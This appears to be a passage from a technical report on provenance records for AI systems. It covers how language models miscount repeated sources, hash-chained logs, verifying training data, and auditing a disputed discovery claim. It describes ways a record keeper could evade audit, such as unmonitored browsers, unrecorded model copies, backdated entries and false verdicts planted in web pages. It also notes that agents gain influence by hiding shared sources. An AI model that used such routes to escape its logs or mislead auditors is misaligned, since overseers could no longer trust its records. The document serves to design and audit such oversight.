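Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos. With one memo, the software that assumed independence reached 40.0%. With 16, it reached 92.7%, the same as the software that corrected for shared memos. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared memo, not from the number of reports.

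All of this comes from one small model and one kind of task, so a keeper who wants to use the formula should measure ρ for its own agents and documents.

### Giving the model a verdict instead of a graph

A language model can often detect that its sources repeat one another and still count them as separate. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 questions about invented places, people and things, with five web pages for each question. All five pages for a question led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. A model failed if it presented the claim as established fact.

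The wording of the weak origin could give it away, so Jiao and colleagues also ran 100 pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral style. The two cases in a pair differed only in two citations, which made the pages lead back to either one origin or two. The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established, out of 100:

| Model | Weak origin | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
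|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers much when the citations changed. Claude Haiku and Sonnet did well on the weak origins because of how those pages were worded, rather than by following the citations. The six models that failed most often justified 79% of their wrong answers by pointing to agreement between several sources. The answers date from June and July 2026, so newer models may do better.

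Jiao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the twelve, extra help on 30 of the questions:

| Help given | Weak claims presented as fact, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The full citation graph | 22 |
| The list of root sources | 6 |
| The verdict on where the claim came from | 0 |

Giving the model the conclusion therefore helped more than giving it the information behind the conclusion. The same was true when one step of a task passed its findings to the next. GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly, but when it then answered from only its own written briefing, it presented 76 of the claims as fact. Attaching its own verdict to the briefing reduced that number to 3.

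Cheaper models can also rely on a verdict from a better one. Four OpenAI models received a briefing and a correct verdict from Claude Opus, but not the web pages. They presented none of 400 weak claims as fact and accepted all 384 claims backed by independent primary records. But when given a weaker model's wrong verdict that the sources were independent, they presented the claim as fact in 159 of 164 cases.

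Since models follow the verdict so closely, it has to be right. Ordinary software can compute the root sets from a knowledge record with complete references, which is an advantage over web pages. The software will give the same answer every time, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. It should give the model a short verdict, such as "six notes, two independent sources", and keep the graph for the auditor.

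The software should also attach this verdict itself, so that nobody can insert a false one through a web page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weight a message according to its claimed source, even if nothing authenticates that claim. Anyone who can write the text can therefore give it more weight by attributing it to a better source.

Some models ignore a note saying that their sources are not independent. Metales and colleagues asked models to judge false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reprints instead of one report, acceptance rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. A note explaining that all three came from one wire story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero, but left Llama 3.2 at 74% and phi4 at 82%. Showing only one report from each group of copies worked better. In a test with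 real news articles into which they had inserted claims, it cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from more than half to 9%. For a model that ignores notes, the software should remove the repeats from the context and keep them in the record.

Another option is to train the model to use the references correctly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on groups of related examples. The models had to keep their estimates unchanged when a report only repeated earlier evidence, and change them by the right amount when a report added a new observation. After eight repetitions of old evidence, a Qwen model with ordinary training shifted its estimate enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. With the new training, it would rise only to 52%. Across both models, the new training reduced this drift by 89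 to 91% and errors in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44%.

The remaining errors were large enough to matter, and a short program could calculate the exact answer from the same prompts. Calculation is therefore better than training when the references and the reliability of each source are known. Training may help when a model has to weigh evidence that no formula covers.

### Separate roots with a shared cause

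Two root sources can still depend on each other in ways the record doesn't show. The rating agency may have based its report on the same bank's payment data, in which case the six notes about Norbury have only one real source. Alpay and Alpay point out that comparing root sets accounts for sources but does not test statistically whether they are independent. Bara adds that no provenance record can rule out hidden common causes. A supplier of information may also deliberately conceal its sources.

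AI models are a common hidden cause of dependence between sources, because companies train them on similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of reports, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

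*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered questions about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Choosing more accurate models may not remove these shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, as do models from the same company.

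But passing two documents through the same model does not always make them dependent. In Bara's test, one model read all 16 memos, and software that treated its reports as independent was still nearly as reliable as it should have been. The model's errors overlapped mainly when it read the same memo. On the legal questions, by contrast, the models had to rely largely on their training.

A recorder can treat the model as an extra root source whenever it adds its own knowledge or judgement. Two of the model's opinions will then share a root, while two figures it copied from separate documents will not. It is hard to tell when the model has added something of its own, because a model that is only supposed to paraphrase may correct or add to the text from what it learned in training.

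### When one source deserves more than one vote

Counting each source once can also be too strict. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with puzzles in which two sources each gave three yes-or-no reports. Each report was right 65% of the time, and Shao and colleagues varied how strongly the errors of reports from one source were correlated. They then calculated how many independent reports the three were worth when they agreed:

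| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Effective number by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula's values are slightly too high in the middle rows because it is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. Counting each source once is correct only in the last row, where the reports are copies.

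Shao and colleagues also asked four models to estimate the answer, with and without an instruction to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their estimates worse when the reports erred independently. Those estimates were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 with exact copies about as much as it hurt with independent errors.

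For a disputed record, the strict count is the better default, because the keeper may gain from overstating its evidence. The verdict on Norbury should give two as the minimum number of independent sources. If the keeper has measured how often its agents make the same mistakes, it can also give the effective number of reports.

### Grading everyone who passed the information on

Independent sources may still be unreliable, so agreement between two anonymous guesses does not establish a fact. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) proposes a remedy from the study of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Muslim scholars recorded each report with its isnād, the complete chain of people who had passed it on. In a separate discipline called rijāl, they graded each of these people for honesty and accuracy.

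Raja applies this to AI systems, where the links in the chain are sources, scrapers, models and people. Each link gets one of four grades, from reliable to rejected, and can have different grades for different subjects. A chain gets the grade of its weakest link, much as MemLineage gives an item the trust level of its least trusted parent. If part of the chain is missing, the grade can be no better than weak. Independent chains can raise a claim's grade only up to a limit, and only if at least one of them meets a minimum standard, so weak sources alone cannot make a claim trustworthy, however many there are.

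Raja's test of independence is stricter than He and Yu's because it doesn't allow the chains to share any link. The bank data and the rating report are separate roots, but the purchasing assistant read both, so notes 1 and 5 would fail. Hadith scholars used the term madār for a person through whom seemingly separate chains all passed, and they treated this as a sign that the chains were less independent. The stricter rule protects against mistakes by the assistant, which the root test doesn't detect. However, a company that sends everything through one assistant could never confirm anything under the stricter rule. A workable compromise is to use the root test to count sources, and to have a person or a different model reread the originals before an important decision.

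Raja tested the grading on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after deliberately corrupting some of them. The system blocked all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected link. Using audits alone, it also assigned suitable grades to three of four scrapers and models with known error rates. It never graded the fourth, a scraper that corrupted 18% of its claims and was the worst of the four. Raja says this scraper handled too few of the claims set aside for grading. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the test, in which claims were distributed among the scrapers evenly at random.

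The system approved no corrupted claims, but it approved only 4.8% of all claims, because its software for finding contradictions could not assess most of the text. Raja therefore could not compare its error rate with that of a less cautious system. The grades are not yet reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding what a model may use, but they can be added to the verdict. For Norbury, the verdict might read: "Six notes, two independent sources. Rating agency: reliable. Bank: reliable. Assistant that wrote all six notes: not yet graded."

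## Finding what the record leaves out

The verdict that two independent sources support Norbury's insolvency counts only the sources that reached the record. Digests, witnesses and timestamps protect an entry once the recorder has written it. They do nothing for an item the recorder never received, and they protect a false entry as well as a true one. Each of these tricks leaves a record that passes every cryptographic check:

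| Gap | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| An item never entered | The assistant reads the news page on 9 March in a browser that the recorder does not monitor, and fetches it again on 12 March | A genuine fetch on 12 March, two days after the order |
| A source left off an entry | The assistant sets a target price using a competitor's confidential quote, but the entry refers only to Norbury's price list | A target price derived from Norbury's own figures |
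| False content entered on time | The company puts up a web page saying that Norbury is trading normally, and has the assistant fetch it on 14 March | A reassuring page, stamped the day before the company paid the deposit |

A hash-chained record can pass every check and still be missing items, because the recorder hashes only what reaches it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, an Internet-Draft on records of automated decisions, calls this problem "integrity without completeness". The draft proposes sequence numbers, Merkle proofs and depositing the chain's latest hash with outside parties. These measures reveal when someone has removed an entry, but they don't reveal an item that was never recorded, because it never received a number and so leaves no gap in the sequence.

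### Proving knowledge and proving ignorance

The company can prove that the assistant had the news page by 12 March with a single entry, even if the rest of the record is incomplete. But to prove that the assistant did not have the page before then, the company has to account for every route by which the page could have reached it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The assistant had the page by 12 March | One entry, its inclusion proof and a timestamp |
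| The assistant did not have the page before 12 March | Everything the system took in before 12 March |
| The target price did not come from the competitor's quote | Everything the system had when it set the price, including what its model learned in training |

Proving that a page is absent from the record itself takes little computation. The company sorts the unsalted digests of all its items, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list, and shows the two neighbours between which the page's digest would fall. An auditor who has checked the sorting then knows that no item in the record has exactly those bytes. The proof does not cover a copy of the page with a different banner, or anything the assistant read that the recorder did not capture.

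A record therefore helps someone who claims priority more than someone accused of copying. OpenAI would have to show that neither its agents nor its staff had the result before 5 September, which requires a record with no relevant gaps. A company that expects such accusations has to work on making its record complete before any dispute begins.

### Declaring what the record must contain

The keeper of a record can state in advance which events it must contain. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) begins its definition of agent nonrepudiation with such a statement, called a designation. In security, nonrepudiation means preventing someone from denying what they did. The designation is a rule that selects the actions the log must cover, such as tool calls, file changes and messages.

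A system has agent nonrepudiation if every action the rule selects has an entry that fixes which agent acted, what its inputs and outputs were, and where the action came in the session. Nobody, including the operator, can later deny or change any of this without a check failing and pointing to the altered entry.

Keita and Homan call a log complete by construction if no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. In a knowledge record, the equivalent is to log every item before the model can read it.

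In Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, an outside server signs the rule for which actions must be logged when the session starts, so the operator cannot narrow it later. They conclude that no designated action can go unlogged. That conclusion is too strong if the operator is the suspect, because K-Veritas records actions on the operator's own computer, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that software of this kind cannot withstand a modified operating system.

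The rule may also be too narrow. If it covers tool calls but not the prompts that staff type, an employee can pass on a rival's idea without breaking the rule. But outsiders can at least read the rule and object to it, and before signing a contract, a customer could insist that it cover staff prompts.

### Closing the other ways in

A gateway can record everything the assistant receives only if all of it passes through the gateway. The keeper therefore has to block direct internet access and shared folders, and record stored memories and changes to the system's instructions. An auditor can test this by putting a different made-up phrase in a web page, an email and a shared file, then asking the assistant about each. If the assistant knows a phrase that has no entry in the record, information is reaching it by an unrecorded route. If the test finds no such phrase, that result covers only the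 routes the auditor tried.

Outsiders also need to know that the gateway runs the software the keeper says it does. With hardware attestation, a chip hashes the software as the machine starts and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. A customer can compare the signed hash with that of the published recorder. Kamimura suggests attestation for the systems that produce logs, and Keita and Homan plan it as the next step for K-Veritas.

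Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker, and it covers only the machine that contains the chip. The company could run a second copy of the assistant on a machine without a recorder and type that copy's conclusions into the first copy.

### Counts and logs that others keep

A researcher might run an experiment twenty times and report only the best result. To expose this, K-Veritas registers every run with its outside server when the run ends, even if the run failed or somebody interrupted it. The final report includes the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the count misses any run made without their software.

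To check a knowledge record for omissions, items should be counted where they enter the AI system and the total compared with the number of entries. If a company's mail server passed 212 messages to the assistant in March and the record has entries for 211, one is missing. The chain's own numbering would not reveal this, because the recorder numbered the 211 entries without a gap. The comparison does not show what the missing message contained, and a company that runs both the mail server and the recorder can change both totals.

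Logs are more convincing if they belong to someone with no reason to protect the keeper:

| Who keeps the log | What it can show | How an omission can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| A website | The company's network requested the news page on 9 March | The assistant read a copy elsewhere, or the site has deleted its old logs |
| A model provider | The number, times and sizes of the company's requests | The company used another account or ran its own model |
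| Another company's agent | It sent a message that the record does not contain | Both companies deleted the message |

The website's log would expose the company's trick with the unmonitored browser. But an ordinary server log is easy to alter, so a site owner with a grudge could invent a visit. The log is much better evidence if the site had already sent the log's heads to a witness.

Agents' logs are easier to compare when they refer to each other. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, when one agent gives another a task, the second agent's entry includes the first agent's identity and the hash of the matching event in the first agent's log. An auditor with both logs can follow the reference from one to the other. If the second agent leaves the whole task out, the first agent's log still shows the request. It does not prove that the request arrived, but a signed receipt would.

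### What a training cutoff shows

These methods cover what a system reads while it works, not what its model learned in training. AI companies often publish a model's training cutoff, the date at which its main collection of training text ends. A model with a cutoff of 1 June should not have learned from that collection about an event on 12 June. The cutoff does not show whether or when the model learned about earlier events.

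Training also continues after the cutoff. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, can add newer material, and those examples may come from users' conversations. In its first statement on the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI said it could not rule out an effect from de-identified user data. That statement concerned this kind of learning, so a cutoff date would not have answered Buckmaster's question.

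A timestamp on the weights sets a firmer limit on what the model could have learned. If a company timestamps the digest of a weights file on 14 August, that file cannot contain anything that first existed on 15 August. The company can prove this even if its record is incomplete, because everything the model learned in training is in the file.

If OpenAI had timestamped its model's weights on 14 August, it could have shown that this version had not learned the pair's main result, though that version might have learned from their earlier drafts. OpenAI would also have had to show that its agents used this version and read nothing about the result while they worked.

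A zero-knowledge proof could show which version the agents used. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a particular model produced a particular output, and recent ones can cover a whole generated text at once. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words, so OpenAI could probably prove only a sample.

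### Committing to the training data

To date what a model learned between two versions, the trainer has to commit to the data as well as the weights:

1. Before each stage of training, it hashes every document, puts the digests in a Merkle tree and has the root stamped.
2. It stamps the digest of the weights before and after the stage.
3. It enters all of these in a hash chain, which fixes the order of the stages.

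With a hash-chained training ledger, an outsider can find out by what date each listed document had entered the weights. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, includes such a ledger. The paper acknowledges that checking the ledger does not show that the training ran as recorded. A trainer could list a clean dataset and train on a different one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to close this gap. They defined a proof of training data as a procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a given set of weights. The trainer gives a verifier its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The initial weights and the order of the documents depend on a random seed, which the trainer must compute from the documents themselves:

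```
seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )
```

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a short number that lets the trainer try several runs. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the whole training order. The order leaves a trace in the checkpoints because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it was just trained on. If the trainer later removes a document from the list, the new list gives an order that does not match the checkpoints. A trainer that also hashed a fresh beacon value into the seed could show that training began after the beacon released that value.

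These tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training, but the verifier cannot test for documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of unrelated data to one of the 18 segments of a training run. The weights changed by an unusually large amount in that segment, and repeating the segment revealed the added data. They concede that the method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations.

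The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts and that data does not exist in advance. And the verifier has to see the trainer's data and weights, which a company may refuse to show a rival.

### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer build the record during training. Training consists of many updates, each of which uses a batch of text to adjust the weights. For every update, their software adds an entry to a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded batch produced the recorded change.

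On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can search the fingerprints for a passage of text. The method protects against undeclared training data even if only the weights are public. If the trainer also discloses its data and code, the method also protects against false claims to have withheld a text.

An undeclared document is likely to escape if it affects only a few updates. Suppose that repeating an update always exposes a false entry, and that the trainer cannot predict which updates the software will repeat. If the software repeats a fraction *p* of them, the trainer gets away with *k* false updates with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*:

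| False updates | Chance of escaping if 1% are repeated | Chance of escaping if 10% are repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the hidden data is enough to poison a model (plant harmful behaviour in it). A copying dispute may involve far less text. Each update in Choi and colleagues' test run used 491,520 tokens, or roughly 370,000 words, so a year of drafts on one mathematical problem could fit into a single update. The trainer would then have a 99% chance of escaping detection, although the model might learn little from training on the drafts once.

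The software that writes the chain runs on the trainer's own machine, and its code is disguised to make it hard to analyse. Liu and Sharma assume without proof that the trainer cannot copy or alter the software, but a trainer with a lot at stake has good reason to try.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that assumption. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed material without seeing it, such as how many training documents share a passage with the Euler drafts.

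Such proofs are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, 1/200 the size of their largest model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because many fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on to the weights. Fine-tuning is also a stage where a company might well use its customers' conversations.

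Some methods called proofs of training don't show which data the trainer used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a stated score on given texts, and it can compare two checkpoints. An auditor could use Buckmaster's drafts to test whether a later checkpoint predicts them better than an earlier one. An improvement would be suspicious, but it could also come from training on similar work by other mathematicians.

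Training is a computation with definite inputs, so a proof that covered it from the random initial weights to the finished model would show that the model was trained on no text outside the committed dataset. No gateway can similarly rule out that a company's employees learned something by another route. Even with such a proof, the model could have learned what the drafts said indirectly, for example if the dataset contained a summary that another model wrote after reading them.

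### Testing a finished model

If a model was trained without such a record, outsiders can only look for traces of a document in the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests do this, typically by checking whether the model predicts the document's text unusually well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that these tests cannot reliably confirm or refute that a particular piece of data was used in training, especially for large models.

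Whole datasets may be easier to check. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) presents a test to show that a trainer did not use a given dataset, and reports that it worked on every dataset and model tried. The test requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It would suit a publisher's archive better than a few drafts by two mathematicians.

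Even when a model repeats a text exactly, that text may not have been in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took texts that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete 40% of them, often because near-copies remained in the data. An exact search of the training data can therefore find no match for a text that the model can reproduce. Such a search could also miss some de-identified data, which was OpenAI's concern, because its wording may differ from the originals.

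Authors can prepare by planting canaries, distinctive sequences that readers do not notice but that change how a model responds if it trains on them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested this approach in 36,000 trials. An author who used a different canary each month could also estimate when a company collected the text. A lack of response to a canary does not prove that the model never saw the document, because the trainer may have removed the canary while cleaning the data.

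Courts have sometimes decided cases without any of these tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that a 2025 decision on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. The paper predicts that technical evidence will matter more when a company admits nothing.

### Reasons to hide a source

A source can be embarrassing because it belongs to a rival, because a contract forbids its use, or because it weakens a claim to have discovered something first. Bara adds that checking for independence creates another reason to hide sources. If a system gives more weight to independent reports, an agent gains influence by hiding that its report shares a source with others, and a group of agents can invent sources that look separate. Designing rules under which nobody gains by misreporting sources is an open problem,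 according to Bara.

A good record can make concealment more tempting, since an accurate entry may help the other side in court. An employee who knows this may read a rival's paper on a personal phone. The parties to a contract can reduce the temptation by agreeing that using an unrecorded source is a breach, and that any doubt about an unmonitored route counts against the party that left it unmonitored.

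Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden source without the record keeper's help. For example, a company might build its model on another developer's and deny it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that the developer can use to find out whether the company's model was trained independently. The tests are expensive to run. They use the order in which the developer's model read its training data, which leaves traces in models derived from that model. The developer can let a third party check the result by disclosing only part of that order, such as the sequence of the Wikipedia articles.

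### Proving that sources are separate without naming them

Two parties may want to show that their sources do not overlap while keeping them secret. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to establish that two reports come from different people without identifying either. A technique called private set intersection does part of this:

1. Each party hashes its root sources, encrypts the digests with its own secret key and sends them to the other.
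2. Each party encrypts the digests it has received with its own key as well. The method gives the same result whichever key comes first, so a source that both parties used produces the same final value in both lists.
3. The parties compare the two lists. If no values match, no source was byte for byte the same.

Each party learns how many sources the other has, but not what they are. The recorder has to keep an unsalted digest of each source for this comparison.

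The technique assumes that both parties enter all their sources, but a party that wants to hide a source will leave it out. Bara suggests that parties commit to their sources beforehand and then prove that the committed sets do not overlap, but leaves this for future work. A commitment made before the dispute would stop a party from later dropping a source it had recorded, but would not ensure that the party recorded every source.

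In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study zero-knowledge proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as a person, an experiment or the web. They prove, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no method can give such proofs for all these computations, even with far more computing time than the original work took. If the source signs each of its answers, efficient zero-knowledge proofs become possible for all these computations, assuming only a collision-resistant hash function.

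If sources were signed, two companies could each prove that their conclusions came from the material they had committed to, and that the two sets of material did not overlap. Most web pages are not signed. An encrypted connection assures a visitor that a page came from the right website, but the visitor cannot use it to prove this to anyone else. For such proofs to work, publishers, rating agencies and model providers would have to start signing what they send.

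## Auditing a disputed claim

Suppose a company announces that on 3 March its AI research assistant independently found a new way to recycle battery cathodes. A university laboratory posted the same method on 10 March and says the company copied it. The company keeps a hash-chained record, and both sides agree to let an auditor examine it.

### Stating the claim before opening the record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until it specifies the policy it has to meet, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The auditor should also set the decision rule before seeing any evidence, so that neither side can change the question to fit the evidence.

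The company's announcement is too vague by this standard because it combines two claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Rule for deciding | Records needed, and who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Priority: the assistant had the method before the posting | An entry describing the method existed before 10 March | The entry (the company's recorder) and a timestamp (an outside authority) |
| Independence: the assistant did not draw on the laboratory's work | None of the method's root sources comes from the laboratory | The full line of derivation (the company's recorder) and logs of what reached the assistant (the company's gateway and outsiders) |

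The record had 100 entries on the evening of 3 March. These five turn out to matter:

| No. | Date | Item | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 February | A chemist's request for a cheaper recycling method | Nothing in the record |
| 57 | 27 February | Seminar notes from the laboratory's website | Nothing in the record |
| 58 | 27 February | The assistant's summary of the notes | 57 |
| 83 | 2 March | Results of a simulation | 41, 58 |
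| 90 | 3 March | Description of the method | 41, 58, 83 |

### Nine checks, in order

The auditor starts with evidence that the company cannot change. A failed check is a reason to investigate, not a verdict, because each kind of failure also has innocent causes:

| Check | A failure may mean | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside heads: do they agree with one another? | The company showed different histories to different parties | A botched recovery from a backup, or heads from a test system |
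| 2. Encoding: does every entry follow the documented format? | Someone rewrote an entry with other software | An update that changed the fields |
| 3. Chain: do the links hold, and do the entries reproduce the outside heads? | Someone edited, inserted, moved or removed an entry | A crash during writing, a disk fault or a lawful deletion |
| 4. Signatures: did the right keys sign while they were valid? | Someone without the key forged a signature | A change of key that nobody documented |
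| 5. Inclusion: do the disputed entries lead to an outside head, and do the stored items match their digests? | The company is presenting a document that it never recorded | An archive that saved a tidied copy of a page |
| 6. Timestamps: do outside dates agree with the entries' own? | The company backdated an entry | Clock drift, or an outage at the timestamp authority |
| 7. Causal references: does each one lead to an earlier entry? | The company hid a source | A source in another system's record |
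| 8. Root sources: does the derivation begin where the company says? | The claimed origin is false | A document that was in the model's context but had no influence |
| 9. Coverage: do outsiders' logs show items that the record lacks? | Material reached the assistant by an unrecorded route | Repeated deliveries that two systems count differently |

The auditor gets the heads directly from the witnesses before asking the company for anything, because the company could supply heads that match a rewritten record. Each head must come with the number of entries it covers, so that the auditor can detect any missing from the end. If the company publishes its heads on a blockchain, there may be two heads from its account for the same position. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the earlier one as genuine and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour.

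In the cathode dispute, a witness has a head from 27 February that covers the first 60 entries and another from 18:00 on 3 March that covers the first 100. The auditor takes a full copy of the company's record and has its digest timestamped, so that neither side can later accuse the auditor of changing it. The entries follow the documented format, and the hash links between them are valid. The first 60 entries reproduce the earlier head and the first 100 reproduce the later one, so nobody has changed them since the witness received those heads. The company's signatures on both heads are also valid.

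Seven digests connect entry 90 to the head for 100 entries. The auditor also has to read the entry's content and follow its references back to choose which other entries to open, because a company making that choice could leave out the seminar notes. The references lead to four other entries, so 95 of the 100 can stay secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design allows this because each entry's content has its own decryption key. They warn that publishing heads does not make the content available, so the parties need a separate agreement on access.

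A chemist then has to judge whether entry 90 describes the method the laboratory posted, because digests cannot show that two differently worded descriptions mean the same thing.

The timestamp authority stamped the head covering 100 entries at 18:02 on 3 March. Entry 90 therefore existed a week before the posting, and the priority claim holds.

The independence claim fails because entry 90 refers to the summary, and the summary refers to the laboratory's notes. These references also show that the notes were available before the company had the method, regardless of the recorded times, so the company's own record supports the laboratory.

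The record does not prove copying, because the recorder may list everything in the model's context as a possible source, and the notes may contain only part of the method. The company can still argue that the assistant added the decisive step, but not that the assistant worked without access to the laboratory's ideas.

The auditor can reach this result without the coverage check because, as Zhao explains, one authenticated exception can contradict a claim even if other records are missing. If the chemist's request had been the method's only root, the auditor would have had to look for unrecorded routes, perhaps starting with the laboratory's web server logs for February.

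Real records are too long to read in full. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package, that the agent behind the Hugging Face break-in took about 17,600 actions over five days. Reading one a minute would take twelve days without a break. Text search also works poorly. In two tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, about one in 77 and one in 13 of its results were relevant, whereas queries that used the entries' fields returned only relevant results.

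### Valid, invalid or indeterminate

The cathode record allowed a clear answer on both claims. When evidence is missing, the auditor needs a third possible verdict. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, set out rules for deciding whether a change to an agent's stored memories, beliefs or permissions was legitimate. Each check ends in a pass, a failure or an unknown, and the test combines the results as follows:

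- Invalid: the evidence contradicts the change on at least one point, even if other evidence is missing.
- Indeterminate: nothing contradicts the change, but some required evidence is missing.
- Valid: every check passes.

Zhao uses nearly the same scheme for claims, with the terms "contradicted", "undecidable" and "supported", and has the auditor name the missing record. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour when it moved its storage, so the verdict is "undecidable".

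The cathode dispute could have a similar gap. Suppose a second AI system reads the web for the assistant, and the company has lost that system's record. The assistant's record still contains the summary, but the summary doesn't name its source, and its causal reference leads to an entry that nobody can produce. The priority claim still holds because it doesn't depend on where the method came from, but the claim of independence can't be settled either way.

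If the summary's entry also contains an unsalted digest of the original document, the laboratory may be able to settle the question by hashing its seminar notes and comparing the two digests. A match would show that the summary came from the notes, so the claim of independence would fail. A mismatch would prove little, because the other system might have fetched a copy with different formatting.

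Suppose now that the notes are in the record, but the company lost contact with the witness and the timestamp authority from 1 to 12 March. Entry 90 is still dated 3 March, but the earliest outside evidence for it comes from two days after the posting. The company may have had the method on 3 March, or it may have copied the posting and backdated the entry, so an auditor cannot determine priority. The claim of independence still fails, because a company that was rewriting its record would hardly have added a reference to its rival's notes.

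A randomness beacon could turn that doubt into a contradiction. If the recorder entered a beacon value from 11 March just before entry 90, it cannot have written entry 90 on 3 March. The verdicts for all four versions are:

| Version of the record | Priority | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with outside timestamps | Valid | Invalid |
| The summary's source is missing | Valid | Indeterminate |
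| The first outside timestamp is from 12 March | Indeterminate | Invalid |
| As above, with a beacon value from 11 March before entry 90 | Invalid | Invalid |

An indeterminate verdict can benefit a dishonest record keeper. In He and Yu's scheme, an invented memory is invalid if an authenticated record of the event contradicts it, but only indeterminate if that record is missing. A company with a damaging record would therefore benefit from losing it. As with unmonitored routes, the parties can agree in advance that any doubt counts against whoever should have kept the record.

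### Dates that are too early or too late

He and Yu's test includes a rule about when an agent learned something:

```
claimed acquisition time ≥ authenticated acquisition time
```

The authenticated time has to come from evidence the agent does not control, such as a gateway's signed log. If the company claims the assistant had the method on 3 March and the authenticated time is 11 March, the claim is invalid. Without an authenticated time, the result is indeterminate.

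The rule applies to each item separately. He and Yu point out that checking only the newest date would miss an old-dated event inserted among newer ones. Their program can apply the rule to a piece of stored knowledge only if the entry has a field for the claimed time.

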